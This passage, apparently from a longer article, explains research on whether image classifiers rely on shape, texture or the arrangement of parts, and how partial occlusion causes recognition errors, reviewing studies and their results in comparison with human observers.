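Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape rather than its texture, leaving out answers that match neither. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 16 categories, and their shape bias was 95.9 per cent. AlexNet's was 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet's 31.2, ResNet-50's 22.1 and VGG-16's 17.2. ResNet-50 gave a 64 per cent probability that the cat with elephant skin was an Indian elephant. Much deeper networks gave similar results, and so did a network trained on a different collection of photographs, so the bias towards texture was not limited to one design or to ImageNet.

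Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether training could change the bias. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the object's outline but made its surface useless for telling classes apart. Small patches were no longer enough to classify the pictures well. When trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the 9-pixel BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of only 10.0 per cent, the 33-pixel version 48.9 per cent and ResNet-50 79.0 per cent. The training also raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict test from 22 to 81 per cent.

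The retrained ResNet-50 also scored 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs without further training on them. It had started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, which makes this score less surprising. Training it on both sets of pictures and then again on ordinary ones gave it a single-answer accuracy of 76.7 per cent, slightly above the original network's 76.1. Using this network in a detector also raised a standard detection score from 70.7 to 75.1. ResNet-50 had therefore learned its preference for texture from its training pictures, and training on different pictures could reverse it.

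However, a network can favour shape over texture by using short pieces of outline, as VGG-19 apparently did with the silhouettes. Shape bias therefore doesn't measure whether a network recognises whole objects.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test measures the wrong thing. When two cues conflict, a network may follow the more prominent one, even if it depends more on the other in ordinary photographs. They also criticise how the test was carried out:

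- The "texture" in the pictures contains more than texture. It also brings in colours and pieces of outline from the second object.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. CNNs that average their feature maps over all positions therefore receive evidence for it from everywhere, while evidence for the shape comes only from where the object is.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

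*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) provides independent evidence that the background matters. The researchers gradually faded the texture behind the object to white. Instead of having the network choose a label, they used a comparison like those used with young children. They gave the network one picture, a second with the same shape and a third with the same texture, then checked whether the second or the third was closer to the first in the network's internal values. With the background texture in place, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match only 2 per cent of the time. With a white background, it chose the shape match slightly more than half the time. A ViT and the vision-language model CLIP chose it 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

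ResNet-50s with random weights also strongly preferred the shape match, so these percentages need to be read with some care. Those networks had learned nothing about objects, but the matching shapes lay in exactly the same place, so overlapping pixels could explain their choices. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and every model still chose the shape more than half the time. The effect of removing the background is thus fairly secure, but a preference for matching shapes does not by itself show that a network has learned what objects look like.

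The objection about the icons is harder to assess. Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and choose by texture, but these participants still leaned noticeably towards shape. This suggests that people find shape hard to ignore, but the answer screen had the same kind of icons, so the control does not rule out their influence.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed measuring how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened and nothing else in the picture points to a different answer. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. To weaken shape, they cut each picture into a grid of 9 large or 36 small tiles and shuffled them. They also converted pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing only one version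 of each picture for a fifth of a second.

The table shows what percentage of its accuracy on the unaltered pictures each system kept. The two ResNet-50s have the same design but were trained differently. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent CNN, and MobileNetV3 is a small one.

| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
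| ResNet-50, older training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (vision-language) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The older ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when smoothing removed much of the texture, but only 28 per cent when the small tiles were shuffled. If it had depended mainly on texture, smoothing should have hurt it most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape (parts and pieces of outline), which fits the results with silhouettes. This changes the argument less than the title of their work suggests, because texture and local shape are both local features. A network can be free of texture bias and still pay little attention to the whole object.

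The large loss from shuffling small tiles doesn't prove that the network used wide arrangements either. Each small tile is about 37 pixels across, so fewer than 2 per cent of randomly placed 33-pixel windows fit inside one tile, and the rest mix pieces of unrelated tiles. Even a BagNet could therefore lose much of its evidence. With 9 tiles, each about 75 pixels across, roughly a third of such windows stay intact. The older ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy with these larger tiles, which suggests that it needed pieces larger than a patch of fur but often much smaller than the object.

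The comparison between shape and texture was also uneven. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Losing shape did more harm, perhaps partly because the pictures lost more shape than texture. Shuffling also creates straight edges that the original lacked, and a network may respond to those as well as to the missing shape.

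The pictures were unusually easy, because the researchers mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the highest confidence. They are therefore likely to contain the features that this kind of network uses best. Some newer training methods also cut out or mix parts of pictures, which could make shuffled tiles more familiar to a network. Only 20 people were tested, but the gap between 76 and 28 per cent is too wide for that to matter much. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from a difference in ordinary recognition and how much from an ability to cope with strange pictures.

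### Measurements from 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original images. In some, one cue is almost invisible. A keyboard with elephant skin, for instance, no longer looks like a keyboard. People agreed poorly when naming the textures, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.73 for the shapes.

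The networks had similar difficulty. When they could choose from all their labels, ImageNet-trained CNNs identified the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither. The formula for shape bias excludes those answers. As a result, a network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent. The networks' success with the "shape" cue correlated with how well they recognised edge drawings, but not with how well they recognised silhouettes. A high score on the cue-conflict test may therefore reflect local edges more than overall shape.

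Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass, are easiest to recognise by shape, and ten, such as strawberry, by texture. Each picture contains only one of the two cues. They score a network by the position of the correct label in its ranking of all labels: first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100. The average over the shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity $s$, the average over the texture pictures is its texture sensitivity $t$, and its texture preference is

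$$\frac{t}{s+t}.$$

By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, or almost no preference between texture and shape, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Across 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so it may be a mistake to treat the two as competing.

The new test also gives a different result for adversarial training, which teaches networks to resist small malicious changes to images. This training seemed to raise the preference for shape on the cue-conflict images more than methods intended to do so, but on the new pictures it did not significantly change the preference or make networks more sensitive to shape.

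However, the value of 0.49 for ResNet-50 may partly reflect how Kim and colleagues designed their test. They picked categories with one especially distinctive cue and made the pictures easy for both people and networks to recognise, and a different selection could give a different balance. They also judged the test partly by whether it confirmed what they expected each training method to do. Their result is strong evidence that the old figure of 77 or 78 per cent texture depends on the images used, but weaker evidence that ResNet-50 relies equally on shape and texture. None of these scores isolates the arrangement of parts, which researchers measure separately with the configural shape score.

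### Why networks differ in the features they use

Training accounts for much of the variation. In the shuffling experiment, a newer training method raised ResNet-50's retained accuracy with small tiles from 28 to 62 per cent, with no change to its design. Burgert and colleagues credit longer training and stronger data augmentation (randomly altering the training pictures). In 2020, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had similarly traced texture bias mainly to training objectives and augmentation. They found that blurring pictures or altering their colours increased shape bias. Both changes make fine surface detail a less dependable guide to the label.

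Design still matters to some extent. Two CNNs, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy with small tiles, despite modern training. MobileNetV3 is small, but EfficientNet has more adjustable weights than ResNet-50, so size can't be the whole reason. Replacing a CNN with a transformer doesn't necessarily change the results. The standard ViT's results were close to those of the better-trained ResNet-50, although the ViT's self-attention can compare distant patches from the first layer.

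Training with text may have a larger effect. Of the twelve models Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP came closest to people when tiles were shuffled or texture was smoothed. When colour was removed, only EfficientNet came slightly closer. One possible reason is that captions describe what is in a picture more than how its surfaces look, so learning to match captions to pictures rewards broader features. Gavrikov and colleagues (2025) also found that vision-language models use shape in a more human-like way. On the pictures Kim and colleagues made, three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, preferred shape. So did versions of DINOv2, which trains on pictures without captions, so a model can learn to prefer shape without text. CLIP-style models also train on far larger collections of pictures than ImageNet, so it is hard to say how much of the effect is due to the text.

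Researchers are still developing ways to make networks favour shape, and some now describe their results more cautiously. *The Shape of Events* (2026) presents a training method based on edges that brought a network's answers on the cue-conflict test much closer to those of humans. On pictures cut into shuffled tiles, the network's accuracy also fell faster than the original's as the tiles got smaller, which suggests that it depended more on intact shape. Even so, the paper describes the change as a shift in preference and does not claim that the network relies less on texture.

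The features a network relies on also depend on the categories it has to tell apart. Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, trained networks to separate pigs from cats, dogs and lions, which all have hair, or from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions, which have little. Weakening the texture of the pigs did more harm in the second case, where hair alone could identify them. These were small experiments with four categories each, but larger ones support the same conclusion. Burgert and colleagues found that when texture was smoothed, networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost far more accuracy than those trained on everyday photographs. They also found that many networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

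Results from ImageNet don't transfer directly to road signs. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, for which fur is useful evidence, but a stop sign and a speed limit sign are both smooth painted metal. A classifier can still separate them by colour, the angle of a corner or the strokes of a letter, each of which can fit inside a small patch.

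## Whether the arrangement of parts affects the answer

A model's preference for shape over texture can come from short pieces of outline, such as the point of a cat's ear, so it does not show that the model uses the arrangement of an object's parts. To test whether arrangement matters, researchers have looked inside networks for units that respond to parts only in certain positions, and have rearranged the parts of objects to see whether the model's label changes.

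### Units that respond to parts in certain positions

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced the connections between individual units of the CNN GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. One unit in a fairly late layer detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of the area its filter covers and to wheels in the lower part. A filter can do this because it has a separate weight for every position it covers. If the weights for a map of wheels are positive only in the bottom rows, only wheels at the bottom raise the unit's output.

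The network's units for dog heads are more elaborate. Over three layers, one set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirror-image set to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Some of these units respond to a head joined to a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side. Later units combine the two sets and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this, because the network could have detected dog heads from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

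Training on ordinary photographs can therefore make a CNN encode some information about how parts are arranged, but it is harder to say how much the final label depends on that information. Olah and colleagues also found connections that bypass the left-facing and right-facing units, so a jumbled head may still produce some response. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its information about cars over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, which makes the detector's effect on the label hard to trace.

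### Silhouettes with the lower half reversed

In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder directly tested how the arrangement of parts affects the label. They cut animal silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. These "Frankensteins" kept most pieces of the original outline, but the legs might face the opposite way from the head. They confused people but not CNNs, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*. Elder warned in YFile, York University's news site, that this difference could be dangerous in real-world uses of AI.

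*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses in the test. Flipping the lower half has no effect if the shape is symmetrical, and black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtler differences in how the parts are arranged.

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), from the same group as the earlier silhouette experiments with VGG-19, concludes that CNNs clearly use local features of contours but "seem to have no access" to global shape. Later measurements suggest that conclusion is too strong even for some ordinary CNNs, and it does not describe the best of the newer transformers.

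### Two animals made from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues tested the effect of arrangement with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces in a different order. The pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time to fit a written description. At each step the model estimated the noise twice, once with the pieces in the wolf order and once in the elephant order. The researchers rearranged the second estimate into the wolf order, added it to the first and used the sum to update the picture. The finished picture fits one description as it stands and the other when its pieces are rearranged. Every description asked for simple black paint on a grey background, so that colour and surface would reveal little about the subject.

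The main set has 72 pairs, covering nine animals: bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. If $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, $y_i$ and $y'_i$ are the correct animals, and $f$ is the model's answer, the configural shape score for $N$ pairs is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ f(x'_i)=y'_i\right].$$

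The term in the sum is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gets one pair in 81 right, or about 1.2 per cent. A system that tallied the contents of the pieces and ignored their order would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would never get a pair right.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, and the table gives the scores of several. DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning it learns from unlabeled pictures, and SigLIP is a vision-language model similar to CLIP.

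| Model | Main training | Both pictures correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets (three versions) | Labelled pictures | 1.4 to 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled pictures | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures alone | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 77.8 |

The two ViT-B/16 models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4 per cent for the one trained on labels and 75.0 per cent for SigLIP), but their configural scores differ by 54 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can use the arrangement of parts.

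People took a similar test. They saw each picture for three-quarters of a second, then half a second of visual noise, and picked one of nine icons. The best models came close to the human score, which Doshi and colleagues show only as a line on a graph.

### What a high or low score means

ResNet-50 named both animals in 12 of the 72 pairs, while guessing would get about one pair right. It was therefore somewhat sensitive to arrangement, although it did much worse than DINOv2 or SigLIP. The scoring is also strict, because a model has to name both pictures in a pair correctly. If ResNet-50's errors on the two pictures were independent, its score of 16.7 per cent would mean that it named about 41 per cent of the individual pictures correctly.

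A model might also pass the test without using the whole object. Rearranging the pieces creates new local patterns at the seams between them, and a model could use these as clues. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets. Each piece is 64 pixels across, so a 33-pixel window crosses at least one seam in about three-quarters of its positions. Yet the 33-pixel BagNet got only four pairs right, and the two versions with smaller windows got one and two. Small patterns at the seams are evidently not enough to pass the test. But a model that combined a few neighbouring pieces, such as those forming a head, could still do well without relating the head to the legs.

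With 72 pairs, a single pair changes the score by 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Doshi and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones, where 1 is perfect. The small number of pairs is therefore not a serious objection to the overall ranking.

The choice of pictures is a bigger concern. They are all paintings of animals generated by one diffusion model, which may produce only some of the arrangements found in real objects. Models trained on captioned pictures from many sources may also have seen more paintings than a model trained on ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can recognise individual anagram pictures. An inability to cope with the style is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but unfamiliarity with it could still explain some of it.

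The researchers also read out the models' answers in different ways. For most models, they took the highest logit among the ImageNet classes for each animal, such as the five classes of cat. For SigLIP, they compared the picture with written category names, so the comparison between the two ViTs does not isolate the effect of training with text. The test also concerns only the layout of the whole object, not how a model builds larger parts out of smaller ones.

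### How much information comes from distant patches

In a ViT, patches exchange information only through self-attention, so researchers can block particular exchanges and observe the effect. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels across. In one layer at a time, they restricted each patch to drawing either on patches within one or two steps of it or on patches further away. In both conditions, the extra vector that summarises the picture could still draw on every patch.

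The configural score was much lower when patches in the middle layers could use information only from their neighbours. The same restriction had less effect in the early and late layers. Blocking only the information from neighbours had little or no effect in any layer. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the early layers process patches fairly locally, the middle layers change how each patch is represented based on distant patches, and the late layers gather the results.

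However, the two restrictions were not equally severe. Only 13 of the 256 patches, including the starting patch, can be reached from a patch near the centre in at most two horizontal or vertical steps. The neighbours-only restriction therefore blocks the other 243 patches, while the opposite restriction blocks only those 13. Some of the difference could come from how much information each restriction removes, but not all of it, because the neighbours-only restriction did much less harm in DINOv2's early and late layers. It also did less harm to the ViT-B/16 trained on labels, although that model had a lower configural score to begin with.

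The experiment also counts a patch as "distant" when it is only three steps away, which is 42 pixels, or less than a fifth of the picture's width. The result shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond a patch's immediate surroundings, but it does not show that every part must influence every other part.

Blocking exchanges in one layer of a deep model may have little effect if other layers can compensate. The researchers therefore also tested four sizes of DINOv2 with distant exchanges blocked in every layer either before or after a chosen point. This time they measured how much the summary vector changed. The middle layers again made the largest difference.

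CNNs have no self-attention to block, so Doshi and colleagues compared them with transformers by measuring how similar a model's internal values were for different pairs of pictures. Some pairs showed different animals made of the same pieces, some showed the same animal made of different pieces, and some had neither in common. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a vision-language model with a configural score of 77.8 per cent, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar values. By the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference, and pictures of the same animal had the most similar values. In ResNet-50, a CNN, sharing pieces mattered more than showing the same animal through to the last layer.

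How a ViT encodes the positions of its patches may also matter. The standard ViT-B/16, which encodes each patch's absolute position, scored 23.6 per cent, while versions that encode patches' positions relative to each other scored between 38.9 and 52.8 per cent. Relative positions may make it easier to learn that a head belongs next to a neck, wherever the animal is in the picture. The comparison supports this explanation only if the versions were otherwise trained similarly.

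The position information can also fade as it passes through the network. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, trained a small network to predict a patch's original position using only its vector at a given layer. They found that ViTs trained on labels lost this information over successive layers. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, found that models with high configural scores kept it into deeper layers. Together, these results suggest that such models do well because they keep track of position while information from distant patches changes how they represent each part.

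### Why training against texture barely changes the score

Doshi and colleagues found that three methods substantially raised networks' shape bias on the cue-conflict test but improved the configural score little or not at all. The methods were training on repainted pictures, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. Across all 86 models, shape bias and the configural score had a correlation of 0.64, so one accounts for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the other.

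An earlier measure supports the same conclusion with ordinary photographs. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, compared a network's internal values before and after altering a picture. A network scored high on their configural index if its values stayed similar when the picture moved, turned or changed size, but changed when the picture's tiles were rearranged. A perfect score was 1. Training on repainted pictures, which greatly increased ResNet-50's shape bias, raised its index only from 0.242 to 0.250. Adversarial training raised shape bias by 0.51 and the index by 0.08. Keeping only the most active units raised shape bias by 0.47 and lowered the index by 0.05.

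This is because these methods discourage reliance on some local features but leave others available. If every training picture has the brushwork of a random painting, the texture of an owl's feathers no longer helps to identify it, but the shape of its eye still does. If the eye is enough to separate the classes, a network can reduce its training loss as much by using the eye as by using the whole outline. Wen and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected a network trained in this way and found that, in a picture of an owl, they were concentrated around the eye. Adversarial training probably has a similar effect, because it discourages reliance on faint patterns that a tiny change could alter, but strong local edges can survive such changes.

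Shape bias can even rise without any change to the network. Doshi and colleagues removed the conflicting texture from the background of the cue-conflict pictures, which left less evidence for the texture's category. As a result, ordinary networks gained about as much shape bias as they would have gained from training on repainted pictures.

Wen and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on a different task. For each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs, they generated two scrambled pictures that kept its local patterns but lost its overall layout. They counted the network's choice of odd one out as the picture for which it computed internal values most different from those for the other two. An ordinary ResNet-50 picked the intact photograph 69.4 per cent of the time. The version trained on repainted pictures did so 52.6 per cent of the time, although it was far better on the cue-conflict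 test. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent. The 32 human participants saw the pictures for eight-tenths of a second and scored 85.5 per cent.

One self-supervised model, a ViT trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images, scored 93.7 per cent, higher than people did. But Doshi and colleagues found that this kind of training was not enough for a high configural score. The odd-one-out test does not require a model to name anything, and both scrambled pictures come from the same synthesis process. A model could therefore distinguish the photograph from the synthetic pictures without recognising how the object's parts fit together. The anagram test is better evidence of whether arrangement affects the label.

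DINOv2's training rewards relating parts to wholes. One copy of the network receives a small crop of a picture and must match the output of another copy that receives a larger view. Doshi and colleagues think this encourages the network to integrate information from distant parts of an image. They suggest captions have a similar effect, since the text describes the whole picture even when the model receives only part of it. Both explanations fit the ranking of models, but the researchers did not test them by training otherwise identical models with and without each objective.

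The configural score also predicts how models perform on some other tests better than shape bias does. Its correlation with resistance to image noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For reliance on the object rather than the background, the figures were 0.76 and 0.32. These correlations do not prove that using configuration causes better performance, because models with high scores also tend to differ in design and amount of training data. Neither test involved covered parts or stickers.

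### When the task requires arrangement

CNNs can learn to use the arrangement of parts when other evidence is scarce. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) showed this in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* by rearranging a network's features instead of the picture. Shuffling tiles of the picture would have cut through parts and created false edges.

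The researchers first trained a CNN with a small receptive field and fixed its weights. They then fed its feature maps to a second network, which could combine information from across the picture. Before the features reached the second network, the researchers could leave each one in place or move it. They used three sets of pictures: black-and-white sketches of 125 kinds of object, photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and ImageNet.

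Adding the second network helped a great deal with sketches when the first network's receptive field was small, but only a little with photographs. Another version tested whether having more layers could explain the improvement. Its extra layers could not combine neighbouring positions, and it improved only slightly. A version trained on features in a fixed but scrambled order improved less on sketches than the one trained on the correct order, and not at all on photographs, so the second network had evidently learned something from the correct arrangement.

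Scrambling the features only during testing led to the same conclusion. Accuracy fell sharply for sketches, moderately for ImageNet and only a little for animal photographs. Moving features to neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less than moving them across the whole picture. Sketches have no fur or colour, so the network had to rely more on their layout to recognise them.

How much a network depends on arrangement can also vary between ImageNet categories. For a network with a receptive field 11 pixels wide, scrambling had little effect on zebras, brain coral or fields of rapeseed, which all have distinctive surfaces. It had a large effect on water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. Among the classes that the network had recognised reliably, some kept 91 per cent of their original score after scrambling and others only 5 per cent.

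Farahat and colleagues found that the networks mostly used arrangement to assemble features of intermediate size, such as the side of a horse's head. They did not find that the networks had learned the shape of whole objects. Even for sketches, increasing the receptive field beyond 47 pixels brought little further improvement, and a square of that width covers only about 4 per cent of the picture. Intermediate features are useful because a short line appears in too many kinds of object to identify one, while a complete horse in a particular pose matches too few other horses.

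The researchers also cropped pictures repeatedly to find the smallest fragment that each network could name. Networks with larger receptive fields could name smaller fragments, particularly in sketches. Access to a larger area of the image had helped them learn more distinctive parts, which they could recognise without the rest of the object.

With artificial pictures, researchers can make the arrangement of parts a more useful cue than local features. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, trained networks to identify figures made of letters, using either local features or their arrangement. Networks that learned the arrangement performed better when the figures turned, changed size or contained new features. When both cues were available, arrangement influenced the networks more than local features did. This shows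 that neural networks have no built-in preference for local features, but the result may not carry over to photographs, where a bit of fur or a wheel is often enough to identify the object.

Arrangement matters in recognizing faces because nearly all faces have the same parts, so the spacing between them helps to tell people apart. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) reports that networks trained to identify faces respond to changes in this spacing. By contrast, the positions of the windows help little in deciding whether something is a house, so a network trained to name kinds of object may ignore details of arrangement that a face recognition network needs.

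Researchers can also make arrangement part of the training task. Wen and colleagues gave each ImageNet class a second version containing scrambled pictures, and trained a network to tell the two versions apart. To name the object in a picture, they added the logits for the two versions of each class. The network became better at distinguishing intact from scrambled layouts, and the method could be combined with training on repainted pictures. Because the scrambled version's logit also counts toward the final label, this training does not force that label to depend on the layout.

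## Why hiding part of an object causes errors

Recognisers and people both make more errors when something covers part of an object. How much worse recognisers do depends on the model and on the occluder, the thing in front. An occluder removes evidence for the correct label, adds its own surface to the picture, and creates edges where it crosses the object.

### How an occluder changes the label

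In a CNN that averages its evidence over the picture, hiding part of an object can change the label because the evidence for each class is unevenly spread. If the hidden part held the same share of every class's evidence, all the logits would shrink in proportion and the top label would stay the same. But cats and dogs, for example, both have fur, four legs and a tail, so a network may tell them apart mainly by the ears and muzzle.

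The table uses invented logits for a photograph of a cat to show how each effect could change the label by itself.

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Suitcase | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Cat |
| Blank card over the ears and muzzle | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | Dog |
| Suitcase in front of the flank | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | Suitcase |
| Board across the flank, its edge resembling a dog's leg | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | Dog |

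The card removes 3 from the cat's logit but only 0.5 from the dog's. The suitcase hides nothing that separates cats from dogs, and the cat's logit would still be the highest if the suitcase were not strong evidence for its own class. The board lowers the cat's and the dog's logits by 1 each, but the false edge adds 2.5 to the dog's.

Covering part of an object with another real object can cause more errors than covering it with a blank mask, partly because the real object's own features activate more misleading units in the network. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* that if a cat sits in front of a car, the units that respond to fur become active and distort the network's response to the car.

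A test in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) supports this. The researchers pasted boxes over objects from 23 classes, including zebra. When the boxes covered more than half of the object, the transformer DeiT labelled 74.8 per cent of the pictures correctly with black boxes, but only 35.9 per cent with zebra-print boxes. The accuracy of the CNN ResNet-50 fell from 54.0 to 40.5 per cent, while that of another transformer, Swin, fell only from 78.5 to 76.2 per cent. The paper does not list the wrong answers, but many were probably "zebra".

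False edges arise because a filter responds to a change in brightness regardless of which object the edge belongs to. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Its output is close to zero on evenly lit fur with a brightness of 150, but jumps to 150 where a black box ends and the fur begins. Later layers process this output like any other part of an outline. People, in contrast, usually see such an edge as part of the nearer object, here the box.

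### An early comparison with people

Zhu and colleagues compared how well people and networks recognised five kinds of vehicle: aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes. They pasted two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, over the vehicle in each of 500 photographs. In 77 per cent of the pictures, these objects hid between 60 and 80 per cent of the vehicle. Twenty-five people typed a name for whatever was inside a red box, with no time limit, and 93.3 per cent of the analysed answers were right.

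The researchers had trained the networks only on vehicles with nothing in front of them. VGG-16 did best, with 62.6 per cent, down from 94.7 per cent on the same photographs with nothing covered. ResNet-18 scored 54.0 per cent and AlexNet 50.0.

The human figure is somewhat inflated. Participants did not know the five categories, and the analysis left out the 5,359 answers, more than a fifth of the total, that did not fit exactly one of them. If all of those counted as errors, human accuracy would be about 73 per cent, and people would lead VGG-16 by about 10 points instead of 31. But the networks had an easier task in one respect, because they only had to choose from five labels.

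The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used few classes and old networks. It showed that a network can recognise complete vehicles almost perfectly and still fail on many partly hidden ones that people recognise.

### People and recognisers on real occlusion

Kassaw and colleagues ran a broader test with more recent models. They cropped about 88,000 pictures of objects from videos in which other things actually passed in front of those objects. The pictures covered 23 classes, mostly animals. All the models had already been trained on ImageNet. The researchers then tuned them on the new classes using only pictures with nothing hidden, so no model could learn what particular occluders looked like.

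For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 552 pictures, eight from each of the 23 classes at each of three levels of occlusion. Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures by clicking through a hierarchy of categories, so nobody had to remember all the class names. The researchers excluded the two people who did consistently worse than others on the same pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

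| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | Over half hidden | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 14.7 |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 | 16.8 |
| DeiT-B with CutMix | 88.6 | 83.2 | 73.4 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 | 17.4 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 | 20.1 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 | 23.9 |

Swin-B and DeiT-B are transformers. Mixup and CutMix are training methods that combine two pictures, Mixup by blending them and CutMix by pasting a piece of one into the other. CompositionalNet is a CNN designed to handle occlusion.

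The best model, Swin-B with Mixup, lost only 2.1 points more than people did. ResNet-50 was much less accurate, but most of its disadvantage was present without occlusion. It was 17.9 points behind Swin-B with nothing hidden and 18.5 points behind with over half hidden. Kassaw and colleagues found that the models that did best on complete objects generally also did best on partly hidden ones. ResNet-50 does look somewhat more fragile when the loss is measured as a share of original accuracy. It kept 77 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Swin-B and 84 per cent for people.

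The small gap between Swin-B and people is uncertain. Each level has only 184 pictures, so the 2.8-point gap at the highest level is about five pictures. Each level also uses different photographs, which may differ in other ways besides how much is hidden. Removing the two weakest participants probably raised the human scores a little, which fit the researchers' aim of estimating the best achievable accuracy.

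The 552 pictures were also relatively clear, because the researchers had filtered out small and blurred objects, so the near-equality with people applies to reasonably large, sharp objects. On the full test set of about 26,400 pictures, the accuracy of Swin-B with Mixup fell from 89.4 per cent with nothing hidden to 59.7 per cent with over half the object hidden, and that of ResNet-50 fell from 79.3 to 46.8 per cent. Nobody measured human accuracy on the full set, so we don't know whether people would also lose about 30 points.

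Three levels are too few to show whether accuracy falls steadily or suddenly. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tests more levels on a related task, working out which way an object is facing. A single black rectangle covered a growing share of the box around each object. Accuracy fell only from 79.8 per cent with nothing covered to 74.8 per cent at 40 per cent coverage. It was 70.8 per cent at half coverage, 44.0 at 70 per cent and 20.4 at 80 per cent. Several visible parts can often support the same answer, so hiding the first few may lower accuracy only slightly. Accuracy may follow a different pattern for naming objects, which may require less detail.

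### Fences, leaves and grids

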